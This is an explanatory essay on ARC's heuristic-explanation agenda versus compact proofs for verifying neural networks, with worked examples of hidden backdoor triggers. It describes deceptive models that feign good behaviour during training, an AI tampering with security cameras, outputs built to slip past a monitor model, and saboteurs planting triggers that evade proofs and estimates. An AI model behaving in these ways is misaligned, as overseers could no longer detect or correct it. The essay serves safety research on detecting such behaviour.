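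A reversible circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output. A random reversible circuit on three bits shuffles the eight possible inputs, so the chance that it leaves them all unchanged is about 1 in 8!, or 1 in 40,320. With ten bits, the chance is about 1 in 1,024!, a number with more than 2,600 digits. If we found a ten-bit circuit that left every input unchanged, we would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

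ARC sees a trained network as a similar case. If its average output is far from what an estimator for random networks predicts, training must have added some structure, and π should describe that structure.

The evidence comes from mathematics and physics. Christiano writes in *returning to arc* that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising computational result well enough for their predictions to roughly agree with experiment. But mathematicians choose which patterns to study, and they may prefer ones that look explainable. Gradient descent doesn't select for this, so its results could include many more patterns that are hard to explain.

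### Obstacles in networks trained on real data

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans, and publicly described the obstacles to them. Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but plausible for mathematical statements, and worries more about networks that learn from the real world.

A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American politics rather than in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if we can accept any regularity, we could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to". We then couldn't use the explanation to learn whether the model was only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities to accept.

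Deciding how much effort to spend on each fact is a related problem. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception.

Explanations in terms of goals are another difficulty. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there, even if we know nothing about the deliveries. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its goal is for the security cameras to show that the diamond is safe. The AI's competence and goal explain the picture equally well whether it protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Some explanations of this kind seem unavoidable in a world full of people and AI systems, but relying on them too heavily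 would hide the tampering we want to detect.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had clearer and bolder answers than when Matolcsi was there. ARC had once considered accepting some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. A good explanation of a chess network should therefore let us calculate how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than we could by playing games with the same amount of computation.

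Brute facts would come in only through the data. Christiano wants to favor simple facts rather than draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim that this particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible method of learning about the data would adopt it as a basic assumption.

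ARC now wants a single explanation of the whole network instead of an explanation of one chosen behaviour. This explanation should have roughly as many parameters as the network, and the estimator should handle unstructured details by spending more time on them. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning whatever helps to predict the model's loss, since the model learned from the same signal. He accepts that if an AI builds or relies on other agents, there is no guarantee those agents will be aligned.

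Learning about the data can be combined with reasoning about the network. For example, suppose that inputs come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and that the network computes x². We could run the network on T sampled inputs and average the outputs. Or we could use the samples only to get an estimate m of the mean input, and then calculate the average output as m² + 1. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is about 6/T for the first method and 4/T for the second. ARC is willing to learn about the data from samples because nothing has optimised nature to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so.

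The reply makes ARC's position easier to test, but it also makes the goal more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. Most of the difficulty moves into explaining purely computational systems, where ARC can't dismiss a failure as an empirical regularity. ARC has spent little time on its proposed treatment of real data, which remains largely untested. Testing it properly would first require an estimator that works on trained networks.

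### Christiano's two bets

In *returning to arc*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first, which he considers "very likely to be true", is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of models with trillions of weights. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

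Mathematicians have explained by hand most of the patterns they found by hand, which is some evidence for the second bet. But gradient descent finds far more complicated things than mathematicians do, and the effort to explain them might grow faster than the effort to find them. The results on random networks are little evidence either way, since nobody had to find an explanation there.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI systems make its work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance, but thinks the chance is much lower.

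Christiano argues that the work is worthwhile even at those odds, partly because, if ARC's approach is wrong, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months.

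## What each approach can assure, and whether they compete

ARC hopes to catch failures that no amount of testing would reveal, such as a network failing only on a rare trigger input. Compact proofs are attractive because they might catch such failures too. How well would each approach handle such a network?

### A network with a trigger

Suppose a network reads 40 bits, and all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) inputs are equally likely. It normally gives the right answer a lead of 20. But one extra neuron counts how many bits match a fixed pattern. If that number is m, the neuron lowers the lead by

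100 × max(0, m − 39)

This is 100 if all 40 bits match and 0 otherwise, so the network fails on exactly one input. At a thousand runs per second, checking every input would take about 35 years.

If we already know the trigger, all the methods work. A single test shows the failure, a proof can treat the trigger as a separate case, and an estimate can include its probability. Now suppose we have only the weights and don't know whether there is a trigger:

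| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A million random tests | Almost certainly no failures |
| Proof that uses only the neuron's range | At least 0% accuracy |
| Proof that checks the first ten bits | At least 99.9% accuracy |
| Proof that checks all 40 bits | At most one input fails |
| Estimate that replaces m with its average | No failures |
| Estimate that treats m as normally distributed | About 6 failures in ten billion |
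| Estimate that treats the bits as independent | One failure in 1.1 trillion |

The first proof can't certify any input, because it has to allow for the neuron subtracting 100 from a lead of only 20. The other two proofs use the fact that one mismatched bit keeps the neuron inactive. Half of all inputs differ from the pattern in the first bit, half of the rest differ in the second, and so on. After ten bits, only one input in 1,024 is left, and after 40, only the trigger remains. C can read the pattern from the signs of the neuron's weights, so whoever writes the proof needs to understand the neuron but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

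The estimates also become more accurate as they use more detail. The crudest estimate uses the average of m, which is 20, far below 39, so it implies that the neuron never fires. Treating m as normally distributed gives a failure rate about 700 times too high, and treating the bits as independent gives the exact answer.

If the analyst overlooks the neuron, the proof loses its whole bound, which forces the analyst to deal with the neuron. The estimate still looks perfect, so the analyst has no sign that anything is missing. In the interview with Filan, Gross compared the extra work to explaining how a person grows, where a complete explanation would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that is lethal in tiny doses. He thinks interpretability researchers spend little time on this part.

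ARC wants to detect deceptive models, which pretend to be benign during training so that they can cause harm later. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident, so a deceptive model should take them much more often, even if still very rarely. An estimate that is 700 times too high could therefore still be useful, as long as it is good enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

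But even that may be hard if the estimate has other errors. Wu's estimate for the transformer that finds the largest number was off by about 2 in 100,000, more than 20 million times the probability of our trigger. In the discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), an ARC researcher listed small estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried them most.

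Every method can also miss a trigger that is absent from the inputs it considers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate may be practically zero on today's inputs and 100% in 2032. A proof or an estimate about today's inputs would miss this, as would sampling. Gross suggests proofs about a much wider distribution, such as all sequences up to a certain length. That would include the dangerous inputs, but as ARC points out, realistic inputs might be a tiny fraction of the total. A bound on average accuracy would then have to be even closer to 100% to rule out such failures.

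### A trigger that someone has hidden

Anyone who inspects the matching neuron can find its trigger. In a harder example from ARC, a model behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies every clause of a certain logic formula.

Suppose the formula has 40 variables, one for each bit, and 400 clauses with three variables each. If we presume the clauses are independent, a random input satisfies them all with probability (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10²⁴. There are 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the chance that any of them is a trigger would be about 7 in a trillion.

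This estimate is reasonable if somebody picked the clauses at random. But a saboteur could choose the trigger first and then write 400 clauses that it satisfies. The trigger then certainly exists, and the estimate is more than 100 billion times too low.

A proof can't contain this mistake. If 13 of the clauses have no variables in common, they are independent for random inputs, so at most (7/8)¹³, or about 18%, of inputs satisfy the formula, and the network is provably at least 82% accurate. However, the same argument gives the same bound for a harmless formula that no input satisfies. To tell the two apart, we have to determine whether the formula has a solution. A computer can do this for 40 variables, but no known method is fast for all large formulas. So the saboteur can't obtain a false guarantee but may be able to prevent anyone from proving a useful one.

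A careless saboteur would leave clues that improve the estimate. If one variable appears in 20 clauses, always without a "not", setting it to TRUE satisfies all 20. Accounting for this makes the estimate about seven times higher. ARC describes ways to make such corrections, but a careful saboteur could balance how often each variable appears with and without a "not".

ARC's plan to build the explanation during training would help here. An explaining algorithm that had tracked the saboteur's work would account for the clauses not being random, and would not treat them as independent.

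The trigger may also be an input that no tester can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. ARC thinks that if an AI system expects somebody to find such an input, an estimate would have to use everything the system knows about the inputs it will encounter.

### Explanations that nobody checks

Wu and colleagues require a verifier to be sound, so a claim that the formula has no solution can't raise the bound unless the verifier confirms it. ARC's estimator can accept such a claim without confirmation.

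The Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* gives two reasons why it is acceptable not to check each explanation separately when one algorithm trains the network and another explains it. One is that the goal already requires explanations to be accurate on average over training runs, so it is enough to establish this for the explaining algorithm.

The other reason is that some true facts have no short proof, as when training picks one of many random networks for its high average output. Similarly, when the formula is harmless, the reassuring fact is that somebody chose its clauses at random, and we can't confirm that by looking at them. If there is a trigger, however, an observer who knows it can prove that it exists by showing it to us.

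If we don't check the explanation, we have to trust the process that produced it, including the record of training. A saboteur could choose the trigger before the recorded run begins and hide it in the starting weights or the data. The explaining algorithm would then miss that step. A developer may be able to guard against this for its own models, but someone who downloads a finished network usually can't.

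The guarantee also holds only on average over training runs. If the networks typically fail on 1% of inputs, and an estimate has to be as accurate as one from 10,000 random samples, its average squared error can be about one in a million. An explaining algorithm could meet this standard even if, in almost one training run in a million, it led to an estimate of no failures for a network that always fails. A few ordinary tests would expose that error, but not a wrong estimate about a rare trigger.

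Finally, we have to trust the explaining algorithm to look for dangerous behaviour. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, one defender of the plan argued that the algorithm should accept a fact without explanation only if training did the same. It would then have to explain a model's deception instead of taking its good behaviour for granted. Matolcsi replied that scheming may be irrelevant to the model's performance in training, so it was unclear why the algorithm would explain it while ignoring many other irrelevant details. ARC now wants to explain the whole network, which would avoid having to choose which details to explain, but it hasn't yet done so for a trained network large enough to matter for safety.

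A compact proof requires trust too, in the argument Q, the code for C, and the choice of inputs and scoring function. But anyone who has the weights can check all of these without knowing how the network was trained. To check one of ARC's explanations in the same way, an outsider might have to repeat the training run with the explaining algorithm attached. Compact proofs are therefore better suited to a regulator or customer who doesn't trust the developer, while ARC's explanations would mainly help a developer who wants to know whether its own model is safe.

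### Whether people need to understand the explanation

People worked out the interpretations behind most compact proofs so far. ARC expects that only algorithms will be able to use explanations of large networks. It contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek.

Compact proofs don't strictly need human understanding either, since a computer can check a proof that nobody can follow. Gross told Filan that if an AI system found a very short proof about a large model, we would at least know that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be translating it into terms people can understand. He is optimistic about solving that problem, though the proof might have to be extremely short and keep the idealised algorithm separate from the argument that the network follows it.

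Gross wants people to understand the proofs partly because nobody has a formal definition of safe behaviour. He would start with a weak substitute, such as a proof that a second model, prompted to flag dangerous outputs from the first, never flags any. The theorem alone wouldn't be very reassuring, because the first model might have learned to produce dangerous outputs that the second misses. But reading a short proof might show us whether the outputs pass because they are harmless or because they mislead the second model.

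ARC has the same problem with its catastrophe detector, which might be a weaker AI system that examines a stronger one's actions. ARC wants an algorithm that would explain why outputs normally pass the detector, flag any that pass for a different reason, and train the model to produce fewer of those. This plan fails if the algorithm can't tell the reasons apart, whereas Gross's needs someone who can understand the proof.

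Both plans also assume that somebody can produce the explanation. Filan said that a short proof of even a weak safety property would be such a powerful result that the other problems are minor by comparison, and this made him more pessimistic. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

### What researchers want from proofs

ARC called the first compact proofs a "useful springboard towards alternatives". Gross and colleagues thought typical-case guarantees might be one way to deal with accumulating errors, but they did not give up on proofs.

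The compact proofs team saw proofs as a way to make automated research trustworthy. In his February 2024 talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asked what we would need to trust an automated system for finding explanations if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow. He answered that we would need formal proof, and that the remaining bottleneck was unstructured noise. The team's October 2024 slides, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs*, called formal proofs "the highest standard of trustworthiness" for explanations.

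By March 2025, Gross had lower expectations for large models. He told Filan that we shouldn't expect compact proofs about the models companies deploy, except ones that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word. He saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about models that developers had modified for the purpose, and thought such proofs might be worth the large effort where the stakes are extremely high.

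He also said that existing interpretability work is "horrible" strictly by the standard of compact proofs, although it is doing decently at discovering meaningful structure. That assessment is useful if we use proofs only to grade explanations, and this use doesn't require guaranteeing anything about a deployed model. The proof doesn't have to be complete either, since a single error term was enough to compare crosscoders.

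The goal of the guaranteed safe AI programme is to obtain guarantees. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series where Louis Jaburi has presented compact proofs, describes the aim as building AI with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees".

Gross illustrates the case for proof with a web browser. Suppose we prove a simple property, that the browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. The proof also rules out any attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code, because such an attack could print a document. Showing that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't be enough, since an attacker would deliberately create the rare conditions. Likewise, showing that a neural network rarely misbehaves isn't enough if it has a hidden trigger and the person who planted it can choose the input.

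Filan noted that it was somewhat unclear whether the programme's proofs are meant to be about an AI system or about what it produces. Gross strongly prefers proofs about what it produces. For a critical task, he would have an AI write an ordinary program and then prove that the program is safe. The program would be much simpler than the AI, and the proof would hold regardless of who wrote the program. Even if the AI had a hidden trigger, a sound checker would accept its program only if the program had the required property.

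Filan objected that some important tasks are hard to handle this way. Planes still have pilots, and airports still have air traffic controllers, apparently because people do parts of these jobs better than any program we know how to verify. Gross accepted that complicated systems may sometimes be necessary. He would first simplify them, learn how they work, and have an AI build a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

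At the time, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the first compact proofs, were founding a startup to verify code with AI assistance. If their approach works, fewer critical tasks will need guarantees about neural networks. It won't help much when the product is advice or conversation, because there is no program to verify.

### Where proofs and estimates fit together

Gross would combine the approaches by proving what he can about the structured parts of a network and using heuristic or sampling arguments for the parts that seem random. He describes this as his own view, "not at all the take of ARC theory".

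We could demand proof for the few parts that are strong enough to change an answer alone, and accept an estimate for the combined effect of thousands of weak ones. In the earlier example of structureless noise, with 10,000 unexplained terms of 0.01 each, at least 6,000 would have to count against the right answer to cancel its lead of 20. If we treat their signs as unrelated and a few hundred turn out to be coordinated, the answer is still almost certainly right. But the neuron in the trigger example can overturn an answer by itself, so assuming it stays inactive is much riskier. This policy would still miss a saboteur who had coordinated thousands of weak terms.

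Filan suggested another combination, in which the checker examines a random sample of the entries in a leftover matrix instead of computing them all. This is safer than assuming the entries themselves are random, because the builder of the network can't know which entries the checker will choose. But a checker that examines 64 of a matrix's 4,096 entries will miss a single dangerous entry 98% of the time. Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for somebody to work on it.

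Proofs can also check estimates. An estimate below a proven minimum must be wrong, though a loose minimum will rarely catch an error, and sampling is usually a better check on average accuracy. Proofs are more useful for rare failures in small networks. In the 40-bit example, the proof that checks every bit shows that at most one input fails, and running the network on that input confirms that it does. This gives the exact failure rate, which nobody could have measured by sampling. Researchers could plant many such triggers and test which estimators detect them.

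The two approaches may be more deeply connected, since the best explanation of ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE was also a proof. A critic of ARC, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, agreed that proof is the "maximally robust limit" of what surprise accounting measures. But the critic saw no defensible link between heuristic arguments and the proofs by Gross and colleagues, and considered ordinary interpretability the natural way to relax those proofs. ARC acknowledged that its reply didn't fully answer this concern.

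Wu's estimate for the transformer roughly follows the cubic proof, which is some evidence of a link. But this is a single case, and ARC doesn't have a general estimator whose results always agree with what people can prove. For now, the idea that a heuristic explanation becomes a proof as it improves is more a design goal than an established fact.

### Where they compete

The approaches require overlapping skills, so they compete for the same small number of researchers. ARC funded the first compact proofs but assigned its own staff to heuristic estimates, and Gross has turned towards verifying code.

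They also compete over how much assurance is enough. The critic of ARC distinguished between making no assumptions and making robust ones, which remain true when a system changes a little. Physicists have made a lot of progress with robust assumptions, and the critic expected the same in AI. But a saboteur can make large changes, so an assumption that is safe for an ordinary network may be unsafe for a sabotaged one.

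If regulators accepted only proofs, they would probably have to reject every large model now in use or rely on testing, which misses rare triggers. If they accepted heuristic estimates, developers would have less reason to simplify their models or replace them with programs that people can verify.
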